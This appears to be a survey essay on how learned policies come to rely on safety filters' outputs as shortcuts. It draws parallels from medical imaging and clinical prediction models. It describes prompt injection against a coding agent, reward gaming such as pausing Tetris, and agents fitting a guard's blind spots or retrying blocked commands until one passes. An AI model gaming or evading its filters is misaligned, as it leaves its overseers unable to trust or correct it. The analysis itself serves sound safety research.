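# Policies that learn to exploit the outputs of safety filters as features

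## Safety filters, policies and shortcuts

A safety filter is software that checks a learned system's inputs or outputs and flags, blocks, replaces or cleans anything it classifies as dangerous. Engineers use these filters on robots, drones, chatbots and coding agents. A system trained with a filter may learn to avoid the hazard or to rely on the filter, and the two look the same as long as the filter works.

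A coding agent is a language model that reads files and web pages and runs commands for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page in the hope that the agent will follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a defence in which a separate classifier scans each file or page before the agent receives it and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt at hijacking. If a developer trained an agent with every hidden instruction marked this way, the agent could learn to look for the warning instead of learning to recognise hidden instructions. Tests in which every hidden instruction is flagged would not reveal which of the two it had learned. An agent that relied on the warning would obey hidden instructions that arrived without one, which could happen if the classifier crashed, a customer ran the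 agent without it, or an attacker found a wording that it missed.

The training in this example is hypothetical. Anthropic describes the warnings as part of the running product and does not say whether Claude trained with them. But a missing warning can mean either that the scanner found nothing or that it never ran, and people already write rules for this ambiguity. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), which has one language model revise the safety rules around another, includes a sample rule that the agent should treat missing verdicts as "not proof of safety or proof of risk" and check the user's original goal for itself.

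### The terms

A *policy* is the learned rule a system uses to choose its next action or output from what it observes. In the coding agent, the policy is the trained network that turns everything the agent has read so far into the next command.

The term *safety filter* comes from control engineering, where it has a narrower sense. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an automatic process that monitors an agent's proposed actions and modifies them when necessary, so that the agent never enters a situation where it may be unable to avoid failure. For example, a filter might brake a robot before it gets too close to a wall to stop. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation, with a filter that changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Reinforcement learning researchers often call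 a filter on actions a *shield*, and language model researchers call theirs a *guard*.

A guard's *verdict* is its explicit judgement on one input or action, such as allow or block. A guard can return more than a verdict. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes an output that states whether the agent's run is safe and can add guidance on what to do. A *signal* is anything a filter emits or leaves behind that a learner can pick up, including verdicts, warning text and a telltale delay before a refused command returns.

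A *feature* is a measurable property of the input that a model uses to decide, such as whether a web page contains the word "ignore". A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but stops doing so when conditions change. The warning is a shortcut for the second of the two coding agents. *Leakage* is information in the training data that reveals the answer and will be absent or different in use. For example, the developer's training files contain leakage if they carry a warning on every malicious page and no others. Leakage is a property of the data, and a model may or may not learn a shortcut from it.

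### Why models take shortcuts

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying them by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, would have fit the training pictures equally well.

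Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by where they fail. Most possible rules fail on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. Others work on new examples but fail when the source changes, and these are shortcuts. Only the intended rule still works after the change. A developer who tests on data from the same source as the training data therefore can't tell a shortcut from the intended rule, however large the test. In their best-known example, a network classifies cows well but fails when a cow is on a beach, because it had learned to detect grass. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) still start from this account in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* when they discuss chest X-ray models that do poorly at new hospitals.

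The network settles on location or grass partly because these cues are easy to learn. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find simple functions, and the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Geirhos and colleagues mention a parallel in animal learning, the blocking effect: an animal that already associates a flash of light with food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food equally well. This suggests, but does not prove, that networks behave similarly. If they do, a filter's warning is close to an ideal shortcut, because it has a fixed form and almost always matches the right answer. Telling a hidden instruction from an innocent one takes some understanding of the text, and the network might never learn to do it once the warning has brought the training error down.

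Language models also learn shortcuts in security training. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that developers had fine-tuned on prompts labelled benign or attack. When given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model with one such defence refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second, compared with 0.5% and 4% before the defence was added. Attacks in this kind of training data often come late in the prompt, and the model had learned to treat late position as a sign of an attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports a similar fault in a model that learned to ignore any instruction in the final sentence of the last message, including the user's own. Randomising where the injected text appeared in training reduced the problem.

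Li and colleagues state the condition for such shortcuts using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If φ is a surface property such as position and z is the label, a model can rely on φ when I(φ; z) is much greater than I(intent; z). Taken literally, this condition cannot be met when the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label completely and no surface property can reveal more about it. A weaker condition seems to be enough, namely that φ predicts the label nearly as well as intent does and is easier to compute.

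### How a filter reaches the learner

Policies mostly learn by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a loop in which the policy receives an observation, takes an action, arrives in a new state and collects a reward, and the training algorithm uses those four values to adjust the policy. The aim is to raise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Imitation learning uses no rewards. Its training data pairs situations with the right actions, and training reduces the difference between the policy's actions and those in the data. A policy under reinforcement learning therefore learns to avoid a bad action only after it has taken the action and received a poor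 reward, while an imitating policy learns only what its examples cover. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) compares pure imitation with a combination of the two methods in teams of simulated robots. A policy that only copied a filtered controller brought 93.2% of robots to their goals and had no means of improving on that controller. Adding a reward with enough weight raised the figure to as much as 97.9%.

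A filter's output can enter this process by three routes.

In the simplest case, the policy observes the filter's output along with its other inputs, as the coding agent does with its warnings. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents this kind of input in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A second model predicted what a proposed action would lead to, and the agent could choose whether to take the prediction into account.

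A filter can also change the policy's actions or its data, and the policy then learns from the result. A shield may replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or it may supply an *action mask*, a list of the actions the policy may choose from. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies a mask at every training step. In *FAITH* (2026), a training method for robots as complicated as humanoids, the task reward has no safety term, and safety influences the task policy only through the filter's changes to the robot's path. Developers also use filters one stage earlier, to clean training sets. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested image generators whose training pools contained nothing that the chosen filter flagged as unsafe. Depending on the pool, 13.8% to 16.6% of their test outputs were still unsafe. The paper's explanation is that a model can combine safe parts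 into an unsafe picture, so removing a hazard from the data did not teach the models to avoid it.

The third route is through the reward or the training label. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from a drone's reward whenever the filter corrects the drone's action. The penalty is α‖u − u′‖², where u is the action the policy proposed, u′ is the action the filter allowed, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues use the filter's corrected action as the example to imitate. The policy doesn't need to receive the filter's output as an input, because that output already affects the reward or label used in training.

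### Three forms of reliance

*Reliance* is how much a policy's good behaviour depends on the filter being present and unchanged. It takes three forms, which fail in different ways.

A policy can rely on a safety filter's output instead of examining the evidence, as the coding agent that looks for warnings does. Zhao and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent received a forecast of zero risk and carried out its planned action without checking further. Experimenters can detect this reliance with a *perturbation test*, in which they replace the filter's output with blank, irrelevant or inverted content and observe whether the policy's behaviour follows the meaning of the new content.

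A policy can fail to learn about a hazard because the filter always deals with it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) explains that an unshielded learner tries an unsafe action, receives a negative reward and stops taking that action. With a standard shield, the unsafe action never runs, so the learner never receives the negative reward and may continue to treat the action as a good option. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy for three robots behind a filter that corrected unsafe moves, then ran it without the filter. The robots all reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision. Training the policy to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions reduced that figure to zero. Running a trained policy without its filter is called a *removal test*, and it is the natural way to expose this problem.

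Finally, a policy can become fitted to the filter's particular errors. The best guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, judged 79.9% of single actions correctly. A policy rewarded for passing such a guard gains as much from an unsafe action that the guard misses as from a safe one. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that exploited a game's score in the same way. It was meant to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost. A removal test may not reveal this problem, because the bad behaviour already happens while the filter is running and approving it. Detecting it requires a judge other than the filter.

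If a policy doesn't learn to recognize the hazard, oversight becomes brittle, because the policy can't avoid the hazard once the filter is removed. If it fits the filter's errors, oversight becomes gameable, even if no one intends it, because ordinary reward-seeking finds the gaps. A policy that reads the filter's signal has some of both problems, because it fails when the signal disappears and can be steered by anyone able to forge or suppress the signal.

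### When relying on the filter is a fault

A policy should still take its filter's output into account, because a scanner built for one job may well be better at it than the agent. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, a shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal while avoiding an adversary, whereas an unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, one that leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. They prove that if a policy is nearly optimal in the filtered world, then running it through that filter comes just as close to the best that any never-failing policy could achieve. Training with the filter therefore sacrifices no performance in the long run. But the proof assumes that the filter does not change over time, and the guarantee covers the policy and filter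 together, not the policy alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robots that compete with each other, calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical", because its policies learn to cooperate with that filter and avoid needless overrides. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that their drone controller may come to depend on the filter, and see no problem as long as the filter stays in place.

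Reliance on a filter's signal becomes a fault when the signal's relation to the hazard changes but the policy stays the same. In training, the policy learns behaviour that suits the probability of danger given each signal, P(hazard | signal). Removing the filter changes that probability, because silence no longer means that anything was checked. The probability also changes if an update moves the filter's threshold or an attacker learns what the filter misses. It can change even when the filter stays the same. The guard that scored 79.9% in *OSGuard* did substantially worse on actions from full tasks to which the testers had added risks, so its "allow" was weaker evidence of safety there. A policy that weighs the evidence as well as the signal has some protection against such changes.

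### What evidence there is

Few studies directly test whether policies learn to exploit the outputs of safety filters as features. A direct test would involve training a policy with access to a filter's output, changing the filter, and measuring whether the policy responds to the hazard or to the filter's output. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other questions.

Medicine has the longest record of models picking up on other people's judgements, from marks on images or from doctors' orders, though those models classify and predict and seldom act. Theoretical work, such as *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), derives what different learning algorithms should do when something overrides their actions, under assumptions that real systems only roughly meet. Some experimenters add a telltale cue to a model's inputs and later remove it, which comes close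 to testing whether a policy exploits a filter, but the cue rarely comes from a working safety filter. Removal tests on simulated robots and games use real filters, most of which the policy cannot see. Language-model agents can see the guard's output, but Zhao and colleagues used off-the-shelf models. Their results therefore show how an agent uses a forecast it has just been given, and leave open how months of training with one would affect it. Other researchers train models on a filter's verdicts, where the main worry is that the model will learn the filter's errors. Documents that companies publish about their products show which signals reach a model in use, but much less often whether the model was also trained on them.

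## Scanner artifacts and annotations in medical images

Medical images contain clues to the diagnosis that don't come from the patient's body, and neural networks have learned shortcuts from two kinds of them. The first kind comes from the machine or the hospital, such as a scanner's usual contrast or the metal letter that a technician places beside the patient to mark left or right. The second comes from a person who has already examined the patient, such as a dermatologist who circles a suspicious mole in ink, or a sonographer who measures a fetus's thigh bone and saves the picture with the measuring marks still on it.

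Only the marks that people leave resemble a safety filter's verdict, because each one records a judgement about the specific case by someone who looked at the same evidence the network should be using. A hospital's marker indicates only how common the disease is among that hospital's patients. The hospital cases still matter because researchers have measured them on a larger scale and because they show how a shortcut can go undetected in ordinary testing.

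### Hospital signatures in pneumonia X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labels also included cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

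A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled score can be higher than both because most of the pneumonia cases in the pool came from Mount Sinai and most of the patients without pneumonia came from the NIH. A network can therefore often rank a pneumonia case above another patient just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

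A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The technicians' metal letters were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

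The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% and 32.8%. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only when they later inspected the images by hand.

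To test whether networks exploit such differences, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new pooled images and 0.732 at Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 at Indiana. The rise on pooled images is solid evidence that the network used the hospital as a feature. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap.

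### COVID-19 and the trouble with external tests

Early networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an even easier shortcut. Their developers had often taken all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type with 408 positive images from scientific papers' figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

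DeGrave and colleagues expected networks trained on the Spanish data to generalize better, because its positive and negative images came from the same region. Those networks also performed well on test images from their own dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so it is unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder.

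They then looked for the features responsible. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output, pointed to the lungs in some images, but also to left-right markers, image edges and arrows. To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In their example, the marker from the positive image raised the log odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The opposite swap lowered the log odds by 5.63. All but a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. This perturbation test on a site marker is much stronger evidence than a saliency map because it shows the diagnosis changing when only the marker changes.

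DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that also works there. Testing at a hospital that supplied none of the training data is the usual advice for catching shortcuts. But if men make up more of the COVID-19 patients than of the other patients at both hospitals, a network that has learned to recognise men will do better than chance at both, and its external score will look like medical skill. The study found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, at hospitals they had never trained on. The position of the shoulders, a cue the COVID-19 networks demonstrably used, also differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets. Half of the networks' performance disappeared in the external test, and some of the rest could come from shared cues like these, so DeGrave and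 colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of disease.

If the same scanner still marks every malicious file, a coding agent tested on unfamiliar software could likewise pass by relying on those marks. An external test can show whether a model relies on a shortcut only if the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can crop out a marker but not a scanner's contrast, because disease also shows up in an X-ray as differences in contrast. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to check for this kind of cue before training a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease, split them at random, and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network that learned to tell the halves apart could only have learned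 the alteration, since the images showed no disease.

Zhang and colleagues then tested each of these detectors on a COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals in the same months. A detector should have an AUROC close to 0.5 on the original dataset and close to 1 after an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness was added. After the detectors passed both tests, the researchers applied them to four other COVID-19 collections. On COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had been trained on COVID-19 images. On the other three collections, which medical professionals had assembled, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

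A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medical collections. A network trained on the dataset from the first test scored 0.78 on that dataset's test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. A developer who compared only each network's score on its own dataset would have picked the one that was nearly useless in other hospitals. The comparison does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the drop, because the sources in COVIDx may differ in other ways and Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the network without those two cues.

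One of the three medical collections also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives, which they paired with negatives from another archive. The collection seems safe, at least for contrast and sharpness, when its positives are paired with its own negatives.

### Attention is weaker evidence than a changed answer

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) looks for such shortcuts inside an image network with 144 attention heads, small components that each draw information from selected parts of the picture. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, one head concentrated on the text in the corner of the image, often a hospital label or patient identifier. Painting over the text raised this head's attention to the lungs by about half in those images and had no such effect in the others. After further training of the whole network on X-rays, the head still concentrated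 on the text in 121 of the 123.

In a network trained to diagnose chest diseases, switching off the head changed 4.9% of diagnoses on the affected images and 5.2% on the rest. Switching off three such heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%. The simpler reading is that the diagnoses barely depended on the text, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many places at once, so that output tests can't detect the shortcut. The head already focused on corner text in a network trained only on general photographs, so this behavior can't have begun with learning that the text was a sign of disease. Erasing the text and comparing the diagnoses would test more directly whether they depend on it.

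Simple correlation can also mislead. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, trained models on artificial pictures in which one feature, such as a colour, usually went with the answer no. They then audited the models on pictures in which it usually went with yes. A method that only correlated features with outputs identified the feature's true effect 18% of the time, compared with 92% for a method that measured how the output responded to changes in the model's internal activity. Audits of an agent and its filter face the same problem, because an agent that recognises danger unaided will also behave cautiously whenever the filter raises a flag.

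### Calipers and text in fetal ultrasound

Authors probably added some of the arrows in the COVID-19 images to point out the disease. Ultrasound images contain many more judgements of this sort. A sonographer examining a fetus moves the probe until the screen shows a standard view, such as a cross-section of the head, then freezes the image, adds a text label, and places calipers, which mark the ends of the distance to be measured. The saved image records an expert's opinion of what is in view and where its edges are. Software that helps find an organ during the scan has to work before these marks exist.

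In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied segmentation networks, which outline organs. They used 3,775 third-trimester images of the fetal head, abdomen and thigh bone (femur) and the mother's cervix. A doctor outlined 13 anatomical structures in the images, and an expert checked the outlines. The researchers used 80% of the images for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

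Lin and colleagues argue that on-screen labels can harm outlining, even though they seem an unlikely shortcut for the task because the word "femur" doesn't show which pixels belong to the femur. A network that has always seen a structure with its label may fail to outline the structure when the label is missing.

They first ran the network twice on the same test images, once as saved and once with the annotations erased by inpainting, which fills a gap with pixels that match its surroundings. They scored the network's outlines with the Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the region the network outlined and B is the region the doctor outlined. It is 100% when the two regions match exactly and zero when they do not overlap.

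| View | Match with doctor, annotations present | Match with doctor, annotations erased | Self-agreement on frozen image, original network | Self-agreement on frozen image, network trained on erased images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 76.97% | 70.85% | 89.07% | 98.39% |
| Abdomen | 82.06% | 78.85% | 94.75% | 98.53% |
| Femur | 93.82% | 91.84% | 91.51% | 95.38% |
| Cervix | 76.29% | 71.81% | 82.42% | 97.00% |

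The network got worse on every view, by 2 to 6 percentage points. It had evidently learned a good deal of anatomy and was using the annotations as an aid. Part of the drop could come from erasing the annotations, since calipers often sit on the edges the network has to find, and inpainting replaces those pixels with estimates.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues collected 110 screen recordings from one hospital, in which the sonographer froze the image and then added the text and calipers. The tissue on the screen did not change, so a network that used only the tissue would have drawn the same outline throughout. Instead, the outline shifted as the marks appeared. The two right-hand columns of the table compare the network's outline at the start with its outline at the end. For the cervix, the original network's starting and final outlines agreed by only 82.42%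 on average, and its agreement on the femur varied widely between recordings.

A network trained on images with the annotations erased drew much more consistent outlines. Lin and colleagues don't report how well those outlines matched the doctor's, and a network can be consistent by drawing the same wrong outline every time.

### How much erasing the annotations recovers

In an earlier study from the same group, *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify the view in an image as head, abdomen, femur or other. A network trained on 2,830 annotated images was right on 97.0% of annotated test images and 85.6% of unannotated ones from the same national database. They then tried six ways of removing the annotations before training. The best two raised accuracy on unannotated images to 93.8%, with no significant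 loss on annotated ones.

Erasing the annotations recovered about 8 of the 11 missing points. The rest may not have been due to the shortcut, because sonographers annotate the images they intend to use, and these tend to be the best ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, the annotated head images had an average quality of 3.76 and the unannotated ones 2.92.

Crude methods of removing the annotations worked nearly as well as sophisticated ones. Covering each annotation with a black box gave 91.7%, even though the box still showed where the calipers had been. Filling the gaps by simple interpolation gave 93.7%, about the same as a neural network designed for the task.

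Mikolaj and colleagues also tested on 9,056 unannotated images from another country, and these results are harder to explain. None of the six methods significantly changed accuracy, which was 80.5% for the original network and ranged from 79.2% to 80.8% with the methods, even though training without the shortcut should have helped on images without annotations. Nearly half of the foreign images belonged to the "other" category, which probably contained different views from those in training, and this may have hidden any benefit.

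They also trained networks on a mixture in which 23% of the images had never been annotated. This raised accuracy on unannotated images from the home database only from 85.6% to 87.4%, while erasing the annotations from the mixture raised it to as much as 94.7%. This suggests that switching off a safety filter for a quarter of training may not prevent a policy from relying on it. However, the unannotated images were also of lower quality, a difference that switching off a filter at random would not cause. Erasing annotations also didn't help in every test, since the unaltered mixture gave the highest accuracy on the foreign images, at 84.7%.

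### Ink, rulers and chest drains

In the ultrasound studies, the network did worse when a mark was missing. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the effect of adding a mark that the evidence does not support, this time in skin images. It used a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The experimenters photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without violet ink from a surgical marker.

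With ink, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles. The ink had mainly pushed the scores up, past the threshold for an alarm. The likely cause is that doctors had marked melanomas more often than harmless moles in the training images, but those images were not examined to confirm this.

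This network could recognise melanomas without ink. It had learned to use both the medical evidence and the ink, so removing the ink hurt its performance much less than adding it to benign lesions. A test that only removes a filter's warnings could miss the same fault in a policy. The tester would also need to add warnings to harmless inputs.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues ran a similar test on a network already on the market, using scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many skin photographs. Four of the scale bars reduced the share of harmless moles that the network recognized as harmless to between 0% and 43.9%, without significantly changing the share of melanomas it caught.

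Rulers in skin images still cause problems. *CAMEO* (2026) describes one that recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, a public skin dataset. The software that the project used to explain its classifier kept highlighting the ruler. The project also used those highlights to create new training images, so the ruler would have spread into them. *CAMEO* also recounts an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, whose skin classifiers remained accurate after the experimenters removed the lesion from the picture. The remaining pixels included hair and frame borders as well as rulers and ink, so the experiment cannot separate clues that reflect doctors' judgements from other clues.

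A chest drain on an X-ray also shows that a doctor has already made a diagnosis. Doctors insert this tube to treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that learned to look for the tube might clear emergency patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who have no tube yet and most need a diagnosis. A policy that relies on its filter's warnings might likewise miss harmful cases that the filter has not flagged.

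### Other remedies

Lin and colleagues complained in 2024 that removing calipers was not standard practice in fetal ultrasound. Some researchers in neighbouring fields now routinely remove such marks. Megahed (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Models for Cardiac Ultrasound View Classification*, erased coloured annotations from heart images before training. A liver cancer project, *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, built a separate model to remove measuring marks. For skin images, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) traced by hand the visible ink marks in a large public dataset, which would let others erase them or test for their influence.

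The closest recent parallel to the ultrasound results comes from chest X-rays. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes software that standardises images, erases text and flags doubtful cases for a radiologist. The team developed and tested it on data from 39 centres in seven countries. The software completely erased the annotations from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to erase. It wrongly painted over part of the lungs in about one image in 200, having mistaken jewellery or metal on clothing for an annotation. A network trained on the original images to recognise frontal X-rays was significantly less accurate on images with the text erased. Networks trained on images without text did well on both the original and the erased versions.

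Randomising a cue is an alternative to removing it. People who photograph moles tend to centre them in the frame, and Lin and colleagues found that a network trained on such pictures could hardly outline a mole near the edge. The network could detect the edge because the software surrounded each image with a border of zeros. When the researchers trained on randomly chosen quarters of the pictures, which put some moles near the edges, performance no longer depended on position. The border remained, but it no longer predicted the answer. *Meta-SecAlign* used the same approach by varying the position of injected text in a language model's training data. Mikolaj and colleagues also placed caliper marks at random on clean ultrasound images, but only to train a network to erase them.

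Other methods change the training or the scores instead of the images. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) adjusts a model's predictions separately for groups such as patients with and without a chest drain, as if the disease were equally common in each group. Its tests on pneumothorax found large improvements over earlier methods. Batchuluun and colleagues penalised a network during training whenever its heat map put more weight outside the lungs than inside. A second penalty applied when the network depended much more on one of texture, shape and brightness than on the other two. Training with both penalties raised its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.899 to 0.931. But the training and test images came from the same multi-source collection, so DeGrave and colleagues' warning applies. A network could also satisfy the heat-map penalty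 while using a scanner's contrast, which is as visible inside the lungs as outside them.

### How a caliper differs from a filter

All of these remedies depend on someone knowing what the cue is, and nobody at Mount Sinai knew until they investigated. Developers of a filtered policy have an easier job because they know exactly where the filter's output enters and can blank, invert or vary it. They also have a reason not to remove it entirely, since the filter's warnings, unlike ink on a mole, are information the policy should use.

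The larger difference is that these networks are classifiers, whose outputs do not affect where the next sonographer places the calipers. No ultrasound network could therefore learn to obtain a more convenient caliper placement. A policy's actions, however, partly determine what its filter will check next. An agent whose commands keep getting blocked can try others until one passes, and training may reward it for doing so. The medical cases are good evidence that networks learn to use people's judgements as features, but they provide no evidence about whether a policy would learn to influence its filter's decisions.

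## Prediction models that read clinicians' decisions

Hospital prediction software can influence the clinical decisions it uses as input. When a doctor orders a blood culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic, the order goes into the patient's electronic record. The software can raise the patient's risk score in response to the order, and a high score can prompt the doctor to order more tests.

These orders are more like a safety filter's output than the annotations on medical images are. A doctor monitors the patient, weighs evidence such as temperature and blood pressure, and places the order because something looks wrong. Any of the three orders can indicate that the doctor suspects sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before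 their doctors do. A model that has learned to rely on these orders will do well on old records but provide little new information to the doctor who placed the orders.

The practical guide *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model predicts a patient's death just as staff disconnect the ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. Free text causes the same problem. According to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), before the formal discharge, doctors' notes often mention plans to send the patient home. Developers usually delete late entries and explicit discharge terms, but indirect hints can remain.

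### What clinicians' actions reveal on their own

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates data that exist because a clinician made a decision from data that measure the patient's body. A non-routine order for a blood test is the first kind of data, and the test's result is the second. The order alone can be very informative, because a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient. Earlier research cited in the paper found that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts taken at unusual hours.

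To measure how well such decisions alone predict outcomes, they trained neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed what staff had done and used on the first day, such as tests, drugs and scans, and basic facts about the patient and the admission, but no test results, vital signs or notes. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models with access to the full record had scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

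The billing models came this close even though their data stopped at midnight and the full-record models had been tuned to two particular hospitals. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed half an hour of information to the billing models and 24 hours to the full-record models. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues infer that many clinical models may be "looking over the shoulders" of clinicians, and that a new model should beat the billing scores before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

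The comparison shows that models using clinicians' actions can come close to a good score. It doesn't show that the full-record models depend on those actions, because a patient's physiology carries much of the same information and the two groups of models used data from different patients. Basic facts about the patient and the admission also accounted for most of the networks' performance before any first-day charges were added.

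Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model that depends on orders could mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The order is still in the record, so the model continues to rate the patient as high risk.

### The censoring test

One way to detect this reliance is to evaluate only the predictions a model made before the clinician acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this test on the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 20 minutes. Epic's record software serves about half of American patients.

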